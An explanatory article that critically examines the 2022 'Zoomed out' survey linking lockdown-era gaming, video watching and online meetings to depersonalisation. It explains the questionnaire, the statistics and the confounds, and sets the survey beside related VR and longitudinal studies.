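# Anna Ciaunica on digital life, lockdown and depersonalisation: the "Zoomed out" studies

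## What is depersonalisation, and why might life on screens bring it on?

Depersonalisation is the feeling of being detached from one's own self, body, thoughts or emotions, while knowing that this is only a feeling. Many people have it briefly. For a small minority, it persists as a psychiatric disorder. In spring 2021, after a winter of Covid-19 restrictions, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Anna Ciaunica and five colleagues asked 622 people about such feelings and about how they had been spending their weeks. They reported in *Zoomed out* (Ciaunica, McEllin and colleagues, 2022) that some kinds of digital media use were associated with more depersonalisation.

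Of the co-authors, Julian Kiverstein and Jakob Hohwy are philosophers of mind, Vittorio Gallese is a neuroscientist, and Luke McEllin and Mateusz Woźniak work in cognitive science. The idea behind their survey predates the pandemic. In "The touched self", a 2017 book chapter, Ciaunica and the psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou proposed that touch between people helps a child develop a sense of self.

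### The feeling and the disorder

People who experience depersonalisation often describe watching their own life from outside, or moving and talking like a robot. Ciaunica and colleagues quote one person who felt no connection with the face in the mirror: "It's like I'm on autopilot in somebody else's body." Derealisation is the related feeling that the world is unreal, distant or dreamlike, as if behind a pane of glass.

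People in this state know they haven't really turned into robots. Clinicians call this "intact reality testing", and Spiegel (2025), in *Depersonalization/Derealization Disorder*, uses it to distinguish the condition from psychosis. A diagnosis of depersonalisation-derealisation disorder also requires that the episodes persist or recur, that they cause real distress or interfere with work or social life, and that no other condition explains them better.

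Most episodes fall well short of that. Tiredness, lack of sleep or a trip to an unfamiliar place can trigger one, and Spiegel estimates that 25 to 75% of people have had at least one passing episode of depersonalisation or derealisation. Only about 1 to 2% ever meet the criteria for the disorder, which begins at 16 on average and rarely after 25.

Yang, Millman and colleagues (2022), in *The Prevalence of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder*, reviewed 23 studies and also found a rate of about 1% in the general population, but around 11% in samples of teenagers and students. They warn that questionnaires produce higher rates than clinical interviews. That probably doesn't fully explain the higher rate among young people, because the same two-question form, with the same cut-off, picked out 11.9% of German pupils aged 12 to 18 and only 0.8% of German adults aged 35 to 74.

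### Putting a number on it

The survey team used the CDS-29, a questionnaire from Sierra and Berrios's *The Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale* (1996). Its 29 statements describe odd experiences over the past six months. Some concern the body (parts of it feel as if they belong to someone else), some the emotions, and some the surroundings, so the total score covers derealisation as well as depersonalisation.

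For each statement, the respondent rates frequency from 0 ("never") to 4 ("all the time") and typical duration from 1 ("few seconds") to 6 ("more than a week"). The item's score is the sum of the two numbers. An invented item might read, "When I climb the stairs, my legs seem to be someone else's." A person who feels this often (2), for a few minutes at a time (2), scores 4. A person who feels it rarely (1), but for about a day (4), scores 5. An answer of "never" scores 0 because there is no duration to rate. The maximum for each item is 10, which gives the scale its range of 0 to 290.

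The score is the sum of these numbers, so someone who had all 29 experiences, but only rarely and for a few seconds at a time, would score 58. The usual cut-off for clinically significant symptoms is 70.

That cut-off comes from work with patients. *The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (2000) introduced the questionnaire and compared 35 people who had the disorder with 22 who had anxiety disorders and 20 who had temporal lobe epilepsy. The scores distinguished the first group from the other two. According to *Italian cross cultural adaptation and validation of the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale CDS*, a threshold of 70 correctly identifies about 76% of people with the disorder and about 87% of those without it. For the Spanish version, Castillo and colleagues (2006) preferred a threshold of 71 in *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale*.

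The proportion of people who reach the cutoff depends heavily on the group surveyed. In the studies that Yang and colleagues collected, 2 of 172 healthy Spanish adults scored at least 71, and 22 of 198 American psychology undergraduates scored at least 70. Among 84 Serbian patients with depression, 40 reached the cutoff. The reviewers suspect that this figure is too high, because some of the questionnaire's statements describe depression just as well. One is about no longer enjoying favourite activities, and a person in lockdown might agree with it without feeling detached from anything. A score above 70 is a reason to look closer but is not enough for a diagnosis.

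### The body in the background

The proposed link between screens and depersonalisation depends on what philosophers and psychologists call the bodily self, which is the sense of being a subject who is located in a body, owns it and acts through it. Several kinds of sensing contribute to it. Interoception is sensing the inside of the body, such as heartbeat, breath and hunger. Proprioception is sensing the position and movement of one's own limbs, which lets a person touch their nose with their eyes shut. Exteroception is sensing the outside world. Someone drinking tea during a video call senses their thirst through interoception and the bend of the elbow lifting the mug through proprioception, but the call itself reaches them only through their eyes and ears.

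Touch doesn't fit neatly into the scheme. A person who lays a hand on a table feels both the table and the hand, whereas someone looking at the table can forget their eyes. Some researchers class slow, caress-like stroking as interoception, on the grounds that it gives people more information about their own bodily and emotional state than about whatever is touching them.

Ciaunica, Roepstorff and colleagues (2021) built a theory on this double character in *Whatever Next and Close to My Self*. They start from predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. The philosopher Andy Clark had summed up the brain's task as working out "whatever next". Ciaunica and colleagues proposed that "next" should refer to space as well as time, and so include whatever is next to the body, since that can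 hurt or help it soonest.

Touch develops before vision, which matters if present experience builds on earlier experience. One study they cite used ultrasound to film five pairs of twins in the womb. At 14 weeks the fetuses were already making movements aimed at their twin, and by 18 weeks these made up a larger share of all their movements. After birth, babies cannot regulate their own bodies and need to be held and fed. So people know other bodies through the skin well before they can recognise a face, including their own. This is decent evidence that touch comes early, but much weaker evidence that an adult's sense of self still depends on touch, and the argument relies on that second claim.

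The authors argue that people stop noticing touch because something is always touching the skin. They call such sensations "transparent" because people feel the world through them without noticing them, much as they look through a clean window. Their main example is clothing, a "second skin" that the wearer forgets about until a label itches. On this view, the skin and what lies against it both separate a person from the world and connect the person to it, and that unnoticed contact helps make both self and world feel real.

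On this view, depersonalisation happens when the connection fails. Some first-person accounts fit. One person told Ciaunica that they sought physical contact with whoever was nearby when the feeling was at its deepest. Another, quoted in the survey paper, likes people to scratch them or twist their arms because it puts them "back in my body". From this, Ciaunica and colleagues guessed that active, close contact with things and people should strengthen the sense of self in people with the disorder, and that experiences at a visual distance, such as seeing oneself in a mirror, should weaken it. They call the whole proposal "speculative". Their new observations come from a pilot in which participants handled unfamiliar objects with their eyes closed and described what they felt, which falls short of testing either guess.

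### Too much self, or too little body?

A companion paper, *I overthink—Therefore I am not* (2022), proposes a mechanism. Ciaunica and Seth wrote it with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, Jakub Limanowski and Casper Hesp. It appeared in a journal two months after the survey, but a preprint had circulated since 2021. The paper uses active inference, a theory that organisms stay alive by predicting their sensations and then either revising the prediction or acting to make it come true.

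Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how reliable the brain takes a source of information to be. In the simplest case, the brain's best estimate is an average of what it expected and what it senses, each weighted by its precision. Suppose a person expects their hand to be at the 0 cm mark on a table, but their senses place it at 10 cm. If the expectation has a precision of 4 and the sensation a precision of 1, the estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 5, or 2 cm. If the sensation's precision rises to 4, the estimate moves to 5 cm. On this theory, paying attention to a signal means raising its precision.

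Movement, by contrast, requires the brain to give less weight to some sensory evidence. To reach for a cherry, the brain predicts the sensations of a moving arm while the senses still indicate a resting one. Unless the brain discounts the evidence of rest, the arm stays where it is. Researchers call this sensory attenuation, and it helps explain why people can't tickle themselves. It also lets people stop noticing their bodies, so that someone running for a ball can think about the ball.

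Ciaunica and colleagues suggest that in depersonalisation the brain fails to turn down signals from the body. Trauma, long stress or a bad drug experience may make the world so unpredictable that the brain treats every one of these signals as urgent. The runner then attends to their own legs, and a gap opens between the "I" who runs and the "I" who watches the running. The person still knows that both are the same "I", so reality testing survives. On this account, the feeling of losing one's self comes from being unable to stop paying attention to it.

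Parts of this had experimental support before the survey. Studies of healthy people had shown that the brain's response to touch drops before and during their own movements, and studies of people with depersonalisation had found unusual physiological responses and differences in the early processing of touch. But the central claim, that failed attenuation produces the feeling of detachment, was a hypothesis. The authors left the detailed mathematics for later work, and they describe the imbalance sometimes as too much weight on prior beliefs about the self and sometimes as too much weight on incoming signals. They also expect people with the disorder to be unusually accurate at sensing the inside of their bodies, but a 2014 study by Michal and colleagues, which the survey paper cites, had found normal accuracy in patients.

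The attenuation account does not by itself predict that screen time is harmful. That prediction comes mostly from the ideas about touch and closeness. The survey team reasoned that films, games and video calls should make depersonalisation worse because they draw attention away from the body. But if the problem is too much attention to oneself, an absorbing game might just as well bring relief. Spiegel notes that some patients do manage their symptoms by keeping their minds busy with other things. Ciaunica's answer seems to be that the two problems make each other worse, because a person cut off from the physical world turns inward and then ruminates. That is possible, but it relies on more than the attenuation account.

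### Lockdown as a test

Ciaunica and colleagues saw lockdown as a chance to study "in the wild" whether people start to feel unreal when they are isolated for months. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that did this, but lockdown put millions of people in a similar situation. They moved less, touched fewer things and fewer people, and did a larger share of their work and socialising through screens, which conveyed only sight and sound.

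Lockdown was not a clean test of whether life on screens brings on depersonalisation, because the pandemic also made people anxious. *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults*, a review of 49 studies, found a strong and consistent association between depersonalisation and symptoms of anxiety and depression. Depersonalisation could therefore have risen during lockdown even if video calls had no effect.

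The team could still compare people who had all lived through restrictions but filled their time differently. They predicted that people who spent more hours on indoor digital activities and online socialising would report more depersonalisation. They expected less among people who spent more hours on outdoor exercise, or on manual work that engages several senses, such as gardening, cooking or pottery. Touch is central to the theory, but the team had to use the hours spent on these activities as a proxy for it.

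## What did the 2022 lockdown survey do and find?

Ciaunica and colleagues ran the survey online from 23 April to 8 May 2021. They recruited 691 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay volunteers to take part in studies. They excluded 69 who had not spent more than a month under lockdown in the previous six months, or who skipped that question. That left 622 people aged 18 to 78, with a median age of 27. Most lived in Europe, and the largest national groups were British, Polish and Portuguese. The paper lists 358 men, 257 women and 74 people who didn't give their gender. These figures add up to 689, so they seem to describe nearly everyone recruited rather than the 622 analysed. The researchers acknowledge that online recruitment under-represents people who rarely use a computer, which is a limitation in a study of screen use.

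The preprint and the published paper report the same data from 622 people, so they are not separate findings. Ciaunica and colleagues first released the preprint as *Zoomed out?*, with a subtitle linking depersonalisation to increased digital media use. *Scientific Reports* received the manuscript in September 2021 and published it in March 2022 under a title without the question mark.

### What the team asked

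Respondents filled in the CDS-29 before the questions about lockdown. They saw the questions one at a time and couldn't go back, so the questions about screens couldn't influence their answers about feeling unreal. But answering 29 questions about feeling detached could have given them a gloomier view of their lockdown.

The CDS-29 has four subscales, which cover odd experiences of the body, emotional numbness, strange-feeling memories and alienation from the surroundings. The subscales were only loosely related in earlier research, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.34, but in this sample the correlations were all above 0.6, so the team used only the total score. Their theory is mainly about the body, but a higher total among gamers could reflect odd bodily experiences, dulled emotions or a sense that the world looks like a dream.

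The team wrote the lifestyle questions themselves. Respondents rated how strongly the restrictions had influenced their life, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very strongly"). They then estimated their weekly hours on eight activities:

- spending time outside the home
- playing computer games
- watching films, series, television and other videos
- meeting people online, by video
- meeting people in person outside the home
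- meeting people in person at home, including the people they lived with
- physical activity
- manual work, such as gardening, painting, pottery or playing an instrument

For each activity, participants picked one of seven bands, from "less than 1 h" to "more than 40 h". They did this once for the last six months and once for life before the pandemic, which by then was more than a year in the past. The team measured change as the number of bands a person moved. Someone who went from half an hour of gaming a week to two hours moved up one band, and so did someone who went from 15 hours to 30. A person who already played for more than 40 hours couldn't register an increase.

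Some of the questions were broad. The one about online meetings named Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Skype but didn't separate a staff meeting from a call to a grandparent, and the one about games didn't separate playing alone from playing with others online. The authors mention text messages and social networks in their introduction but didn't ask about either.

### How people's weeks changed

Time spent in online meetings rose the most, from a median of 1–3 hours a week before the pandemic to 5–10 during lockdown. Median time spent watching video rose from 5–10 hours a week to 10–20. Time spent on gaming and manual work also rose, but not by enough to change the median.

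Time outside the home fell from 10–20 hours a week to 3–5, and meeting people outside the home fell from 3–5 hours to less than one. Exercise dropped slightly. Meeting people at home also fell, from 1–3 hours to less than one, which is strange because the question included housemates and family. It seems more likely that many respondents took the question to be about visitors than that many lived alone.

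The team then used principal components analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, to find patterns in people's habits. During lockdown, gaming, watching video and online meetings formed one group, while time outside, meeting people outside, exercise and manual work formed another. The two groups were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so heavy screen users, on the whole, did about as much outdoor and physical activity as other people.

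People who had cut back most on going out and seeing others tended to report the largest increases in screen time, and to say that lockdown had affected them strongly. A rise in someone's gaming hours therefore partly reflects how much else they had stopped doing, which makes the correlations with depersonalisation harder to interpret.

### Kendall's tau and the Bayes factor

A band such as "5–10 h" gives an order but not an exact number, so the team measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which uses only order. Van Doorn, Ly and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach*, define it by comparing people two at a time. A pair is concordant if the person who is higher on one measure is also higher on the other, and discordant if that person is lower on the other. Then

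tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

If four people, ordered from least to most gaming, have CDS-29 scores of 20, 45, 30 and 60, five of their six pairs are concordant, meaning that the person who games more has the higher score. The second and third people form the one discordant pair, because the one who games more has the lower score (30 against 45). Tau is therefore (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. It would be 1 if every pair were concordant and −1 if every pair were discordant. The survey's 622 respondents make 193,131 pairs. In many of these, both people chose the same band, so the team used tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.1 means that 55% of pairs are concordant and 45% are discordant.

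For each correlation, the paper gives a p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong if the two things were unrelated. It also gives a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A BF10 of 5 means the data are five times more likely if there is a correlation than if there is none. BF01 is the reverse comparison, equal to 1 divided by BF10. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence that there is no correlation from a lack of evidence.

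The team calculated its Bayes factors with JASP, a free program. Van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2020), in *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, offer a rule of thumb that 1 to 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and anything above 10 is strong. They also warn against making too much of a factor of 3. A Bayes factor measures how far the data should shift a reader's opinion, so the reader's conclusion also depends on their starting opinion. Suppose a sceptic thinks the odds of a correlation are 1 to 4. A BF10 of 3.2 raises those odds to 0.8 to 1, so the sceptic would still think a correlation slightly less likely than not.

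### The correlations with depersonalisation

The table shows how each answer correlated with the total CDS-29 score.

| | During lockdown: tau (p) | BF10 | Change since before the pandemic: tau (p) | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt impact of lockdown | 0.151 (< .001) | 420,000 | not applicable | |
| Playing computer games | 0.100 (< .001) | 55.8 | 0.138 (< .001) | 27,880 |
| Watching video | 0.026 (.383) | 0.08 | 0.109 (< .001) | 194 |
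| Online meetings | 0.077 (.008) | 3.2 | 0.054 (.063) | 0.41 |
| Physical activity | −0.066 (.027) | 1.07 | −0.027 (.354) | 0.09 |
| Manual work | 0.043 (.150) | 0.20 | 0.022 (.476) | 0.07 |
| Time outside the home | −0.030 (.300) | 0.10 | −0.019 (.510) | 0.07 |
| Meeting in person, outside | −0.009 (.771) | 0.06 | −0.015 (.606) | 0.06 |
| Meeting in person, at home | −0.002 (.947) | 0.05 | 0.023 (.429) | 0.08 |

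The team tested these 17 correlations without correcting for the number of tests. With a threshold of .05, chance alone would produce about one "significant" result in 17. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about .003. Felt impact, both gaming results and the increase in watching video remain significant at that threshold, but online meetings and exercise don't.

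Gaming has the most consistent link with depersonalisation of any activity. People who played more during lockdown scored higher for depersonalisation, and so did people who were playing more than they used to. Ciaunica and colleagues suggest this is because gaming stimulates the eyes and ears while the body does little more than press buttons, and because it shifts players' attention from their own body to an avatar's.

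The results for watching video are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of bodily stimulation causes depersonalisation. Watching video involves even less movement and touch than gaming, and the median respondent spent far more time on it, yet the hours people watched did not correlate with depersonalisation (BF01 = 12.1, strong evidence of no correlation). Only an increase in watching was associated with higher scores, which seems more like a sign that something in the person's life had changed than an effect of screens on the body. The explanation about avatars avoids this difficulty, since people watching a film don't control a character, but the survey had no question that could test it.

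The result for online meetings, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker than the one for gaming. People who spent more hours in online meetings scored a little higher, and the Bayes factor of 3.2 only just reaches the "moderate" range.

The data gave less support to the predictions about protective activities. The authors describe the link between exercise and lower depersonalisation as weak but significant. The p-value of .027 supports that description, but the Bayes factor of 1.07 means that the data fit a correlation and no correlation about equally well. The authors also expected manual work to help, but its correlation with depersonalisation was close to zero and, if anything, in the opposite direction.

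Meeting people in person, at home or elsewhere, showed no link either. The BF01 values range from about 13 to 19, nominally strong evidence against a correlation. The authors still call the matter inconclusive, which is reasonable because more than half of the respondents were in the lowest band for these meetings, leaving little variation. The survey also didn't record whether people had physical contact or kept their distance when they met.

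### Duller joys, sharper fears

Respondents also rated how vividly they experienced positive and negative emotions compared with before the pandemic. People who scored higher on the CDS-29 tended to report that positive emotions such as joy and love had become less vivid (tau = −0.21) and that negative ones such as fear and anger had become more vivid (0.19). Both correlations are stronger than the one for any activity, and both have Bayes factors in the billions.

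The fading of positive emotions partly reflects how depersonalisation was measured, because the CDS-29 includes items on emotional numbness. The sharper negative emotions are more surprising, since one might expect numbness to dull those too. Ciaunica and colleagues recall a patient who said he had no emotions and was very unhappy about it. When questioned further, he described inner turmoil but little response to events or people around him. They take this as a sign that depersonalisation traps people in their own heads. They also offer the simpler explanation that the pandemic was stressful and made people anxious.

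### "Increased" online meetings

In the abstract, the authors write that "increased use of digital media-based activities and online social e-meetings" correlated with depersonalisation. In the discussion, they specify that the increase is relative to the period before lockdown. The table supports this for gaming and watching video but not for online meetings, where only the hours during lockdown correlated with the CDS-29 score. The authors acknowledge this in one passage of the discussion, writing that the difference between lockdown and pre-lockdown "did not reveal any effect".

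The gap between the two results is small (0.077 against 0.054), and a BF01 of 2.4 is only weak evidence that the increase doesn't matter, so the survey leaves that question open. But readers of the abstract will probably think it found that people felt less real as they moved their social lives onto Zoom. The word "social" adds to this impression, although nobody asked participants whether their meetings were for work or for company.

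Mateusz Woźniak, a co-author, goes further in a summary on his website, *Depersonalization and self-representation*. He asks whether living through a screen changes how real people feel to themselves, and writes that "the answer was yes". He says that people who increased their time on video calls, social media and online gaming reported more depersonalisation and derealisation. The claim about gaming is roughly right, although the survey asked about all computer games, not just online ones. The claim about video calls repeats the mistake in the abstract, and the claim about social media is unsupported because the survey didn't ask about it.

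## Does the evidence show that digital media use causes depersonalisation?

The correlations behind Woźniak's "yes" are small. Kendall's tau usually comes out lower than the more familiar Pearson correlation, r, which makes its size easy to misjudge. If both variables follow a normal distribution, then

r = sin(π × tau / 2).

The conversion from tau to r is only approximate because the survey recorded hours in bands and most CDS-29 scores were towards the low end of the scale. The tau of 0.077 for hours in online meetings converts to an r of about 0.12. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which is 1.5% for online meetings. Increased gaming had the strongest link of any activity, with a tau of 0.138, which converts to an r of about 0.22 and a share of 4.6%.

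CDS-29 scores in the survey averaged 49, with a standard deviation of 35.9, a measure of how far scores typically fell from the average. On these figures, a person one standard deviation above average for time in online meetings would typically score about 4 points more than the average respondent. For increased gaming, the difference would be about 8 points. Neither difference would take a typical person near the cut-off of 70. The real links may be somewhat stronger, because people estimated their weekly hours and then picked a band, and such crude measurement usually weakens correlations.

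The gaming results are unlikely to be due to chance, because they remain significant even when the significance threshold is divided by 17. This strict correction guards against even one false positive, but it misses some real effects. Online meetings, with a p-value of .008, fail it but pass the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results it accepts. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with .05 × k / 17. Online meetings rank fifth, so their limit is .0147. Exercise ranks sixth, and its p-value of .027 is above the limit of .0176.

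Gwyther, Lenggenhager and colleagues (2024) used the milder correction in *Examining the association between depersonalisation traits and the bodily self*, a later survey that Ciaunica co-wrote, so it would have been a reasonable choice here too. Still, the result for online meetings depends on which correction is chosen.

### Screens, or something behind them?

Gaming and depersonalisation could be correlated because gaming makes people feel detached, because people who already feel detached turn to games, or because anxiety, low mood or isolation increases both. The survey questioned everyone only once, so these explanations are very hard to tell apart.

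Ciaunica and colleagues call the direction of causation an open question and present their own explanation as speculation. But elsewhere in the discussion they write that the findings seem to provide "strong support" for the hypothesis that distracting oneself from bodily feelings with audiovisual material leads to more depersonalisation. Small correlations from a single survey can't provide strong support for a causal claim.

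Some evidence supports the reverse explanation. Matiz, D'Antoni and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and Problematic Internet Use in Adolescents*, surveyed 243 pupils in Udine, Italy, in the first half of 2020. They asked about loneliness, problematic internet use (use that pupils struggled to control) and dissociation, a broader category that includes depersonalisation, memory gaps and deep absorption. Dissociation and problematic internet use correlated at 0.44. Lonelier pupils also reported more problematic use, but this link shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included dissociation.

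Matiz and colleagues suggest that loneliness makes teenagers dissociate, and that dissociating draws them online, where they may get stuck in a vicious circle. But these researchers, too, questioned each pupil only once. They assumed in their model that loneliness comes first and internet use last, and the model's good fit doesn't show that things happened in that order.

Anxiety and depression could plausibly cause both heavy digital media use and depersonalisation, and the lockdown survey didn't measure either. In one study covered by *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults*, 49 of 61 patients with panic disorder experienced depersonalisation or derealisation while panicking. Anxiety and depression are also more common among heavy phone users. *Problematic smartphone usage in the Austrian general population* draws on surveys of 3,052 people in 2022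 and 2024. Of those who used their phone for less than an hour a day, 12.5% had clinically relevant depression, compared with 57.8% of those who used it for more than eight hours. For anxiety, the figures were 6.7% and 47%.

Age could also contribute, since young people are more prone to depersonalisation and probably play more games. "Zoomed out" doesn't adjust its correlations for any of this.

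If two things are correlated only because of a third factor, their correlation is the product of their correlations with that factor. Suppose that anxiety correlates at 0.5 with depersonalisation and at 0.25 with time in online meetings. Meetings and depersonalisation would then correlate at about 0.12, as the survey found, even if meetings had no effect on depersonalisation. To explain the result for increased gaming in the same way, anxiety would have to correlate with increased gaming at 0.44. So strong a correlation seems unlikely, but several factors together might explain the result.

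The survey did include one possible common cause, how strongly people felt that the restrictions had affected their lives. After conversion to r, this rating correlated at about 0.23 with depersonalisation and 0.20 with increased gaming. If the rating alone explained the link between the two, they would correlate at about 0.05 (the product of those figures), roughly a fifth of the actual 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.08 for increased video watching, nearly half of the actual 0.17, and 0.07 for increased online meetings, most of the actual 0.08. Allowing for the rating therefore leaves most of the link with gaming but almost none of the already weak link with online meetings.

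This check is rough because, as Ciaunica and colleagues point out, people who feel detached may rate the same restrictions as more disruptive. They also acknowledge that people may not accurately remember their habits from before the pandemic. They put the gap at "probably six to nine months", but it was more than a year. Errors in memory may also be related to depersonalisation, because some of the CDS-29's statements are about memories that feel strange or distant, and people who agree with them might recall life before the pandemic differently from people who don't.

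### Did lockdown make people feel less real?

Ideally, as the authors say, they would have tested the same people before the pandemic. Instead, they compared their respondents' scores with those in older studies. They reasoned that if detached people had simply rated lockdown as more disruptive, the average CDS-29 score should have been no higher than before. It was about three times as high as in a 2014 study of 300 people, where the average was 16.3 and only 2% scored 70 or more. In the lockdown survey, 24% did. (The paper describes the 300 as Italian, but the study it cites took place in Puerto Rico.)

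| Sample | People | Average CDS-29 score |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese comparison group without the disorder, published 2009 | not given | 15.1 |
| Puerto Rican study, published 2014 | 300 | 16.3 |
| Random sample from a small city in Virginia, published 2009 | 256 | 20.1 |
| Subscribers to a parapsychology newsletter, published 2009 | 591 | 37.2 |
| Lockdown survey, spring 2021 | 622 | 49.3 |
| Gwyther and colleagues, November 2021 to January 2022 | 514 | 54.8 |

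Ciaunica and colleagues see the difference as indirect support for a causal link between lockdown and depersonalisation. But the two groups from 2009, the Virginians and the newsletter subscribers, differ by 17 points even though the same researchers studied both and neither was in lockdown. The authors reasonably suggest that people interested in parapsychology may report more unusual experiences, but people who sign up for online psychology studies may be unusual too.

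The later survey, by Gwyther and colleagues, adds to this doubt. They recruited through social media, Prolific and a pool of past participants in Ciaunica's studies. Their questions covered the past six months, mostly after the lockdown that "Zoomed out" examined. They also excluded anyone taking antidepressants or antipsychotics, which, if anything, should have lowered the scores. Yet the median score was 42, almost the same as the 41 in the lockdown survey, and the average was higher.

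The pandemic's effect may have lasted, the earlier participants may have raised the scores, or online volunteers may score in the 40s or 50s at any time. An average from Prolific or a similar panel before 2020 would help to distinguish these explanations, but Ciaunica and colleagues don't have one.

Their other indirect evidence has a similar problem. They took the unusually strong correlations between the CDS-29's four subscales as a sign that shared restrictions had made people's experiences more uniform. The correlations were even stronger in the later survey, at 0.66 to 0.88. Gwyther and colleagues suggest that recruiting people online rather than in person may explain this.

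Other studies from the period make a threefold rise look unlikely. *Vocational factors and mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a German cohort of about 6,000 middle-aged and older adults who answered the same questionnaires twice before the pandemic and twice during it. Their average depression score was 3.9 and then 4.2 before the pandemic, and 4.1 both times during it, but the proportion with clinically relevant depression rose from 7.6% at the last check before the pandemic to 9.2% at the last one during it. These people were much older than the survey's respondents, and the figures are for depression, not depersonalisation, but the study at least followed the same people over time.

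In Matiz and colleagues' study in Italy, 38% of pupils answered before the school closures and the rest after. Timing made no significant difference to dissociation. However, the two groups were different pupils, and the analysis adjusted for loneliness, which could have hidden any effect lockdown had on dissociation by making pupils lonelier.

"Zoomed out" had no comparison group of its own, and the people it excluded because they had experienced little or no lockdown were too few to serve as one. The team compared participants from the six most common countries of residence to check whether they felt equally affected by lockdown, and found that they did. But the main text doesn't compare depersonalisation between countries with strict and mild restrictions.

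### Experiments with virtual reality

Researchers can rule out the reverse explanation by running an experiment in which they decide who uses which screen. *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (Dolan, 2022) describes such an experiment by Carina Peckmann, Niclas Braun and four colleagues. They randomly assigned 80 healthy people to play the fantasy game *Skyrim* for half an hour, either in a virtual reality (VR) headset or on an ordinary computer screen. Participants filled in a version of the Cambridge scale about their current state just before playing, just after, a day later and a week later.

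Depersonalisation and derealisation tended to rise in both groups immediately after the game, and they rose more in the VR group. The symptoms were mild, and Braun told Dolan that they appeared only directly after use. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, the difference between them is good evidence that VR can briefly cause these feelings. The evidence about ordinary gaming is weaker. Everyone in the trial played a game, so the rise in the computer group could have come from sitting still for half an hour or from answering the same unusual questions again.

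A brief effect could still raise scores in the lockdown survey, because the CDS-29 counts short episodes if they happen often enough. Someone who felt slightly unreal for a few minutes after every gaming session could score fairly high over six months without ever having a lasting problem. If so, people who use VR a lot should report more symptoms.

Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023), in *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, looked for this pattern among 754 VR users. They registered their study plan in advance, which limits the freedom to pick out interesting results. After adjusting for other factors, they found no linear association between symptoms and hours of VR use over the past six months. They concluded that common VR experiences don't cause long-term depersonalisation in most users.

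That conclusion is plausible, but it too relies on a single survey. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann also found that symptoms were more common among newer users and people who had longer sessions. Experienced users may have fewer symptoms because they have got used to VR, or because people who feel strange afterwards give it up. If those people give it up, the remaining users would make VR look safer than it is. Symptoms were also more common among people who felt more strongly that the virtual body was their own, which fits Ciaunica and colleagues' suggestion that an avatar draws attention away from the player's real body.

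A newer experiment is harder to reconcile with the other half of their theory, that moving the body protects against depersonalisation. In *Immersive Virtual Reality Gameplay Alters Embodiment, Time Perception, and States of Consciousness*, De Pisapia, Polo and Signorelli (2026) had students play the same 35-minute part of *Half-Life: Alyx* in one of three ways. Some sat at a computer, some stood fairly still in a headset, and some walked in a headset on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. The students then rated how much their state of consciousness had changed.

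Both headset groups scored higher than the computer group on "positive depersonalization", by about 0.8 standard deviations. The headset users who walked scored no lower than those who stood still, and only the walkers reported significantly more disembodiment than the computer group. If bodily passivity were the main problem, walking should have helped. But walking in a harness on a slippery platform may itself produce odd bodily sensations.

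The study has other weaknesses as a test of "Zoomed out". Positive depersonalisation differs from the distressing estrangement that people with the disorder describe. De Pisapia and colleagues didn't measure it before the game, and each group ended up with only 24 people. Of the 37 people assigned to the standing VR group, 13 dropped out, mostly because they felt sick, compared with 1 of 25 in the computer group. The people who finished may therefore differ between groups in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

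*Body-technology interfaces* (2026) goes well beyond these findings. It proposes a "virtual depersonalization disorder", in which people feel estranged from their physical body long after they have taken off the headset. This is not an established diagnosis, and the survey of VR users suggests that such cases, if they occur, are uncommon.

These experiments show that an immersive game can briefly change how people feel, which makes a causal effect of gaming more believable. None of them involved video calls, so the causal claim about online meetings still depends on the survey's weak correlation and the theory about touch.

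### Following people over time

Half-hour experiments can't show what years of screen use do. Researchers would need to track both screen habits and depersonalisation in the same people over the long term, and recent long-term studies tend to measure only one of the two.

*Longitudinal Effects of Adolescent Digital Media Use on Mental Health* (Watson, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 6,767 Americans first questioned in 1994, at ages 11 to 17, and last questioned in 2008–09. About 3% had consistently high digital media use. As young adults, they had poorer short-term memory than the low-use majority and were more likely to have attempted suicide in the past year. The researchers also looked at depression and anxiety, but not at depersonalisation. "Digital media" here meant mainly television, videos and games, with the internet added only in the last round, so the study offers little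 evidence about a life of video calls.

According to *Childhood and contemporaneous inflammation in depersonalisation and derealisation* (2026), participants in a long-running British birth cohort were asked at ages 12, 17 and 24 whether they had ever felt that they were "not a real person". About 8% said yes at 12, and 3 to 4% at the later ages. The researchers compared the answers with signs of inflammation in the blood but didn't examine screen use.

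Repeated measurements may not quickly show whether digital media use causes depersonalisation. Depression is far more widely studied than depersonalisation, and researchers have already followed gamers over time to see whether problem gaming leads to depression or the other way round, but the direction is still unclear. *Longitudinal Relations Between Internet Gaming Disorder Symptoms, Depressive Symptoms, and Hikikomori Symptoms* (2026), which also deals with severe social withdrawal ("hikikomori"), describes the results so far as few and mixed.

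## Does meeting through a screen weaken the sense of having a body?

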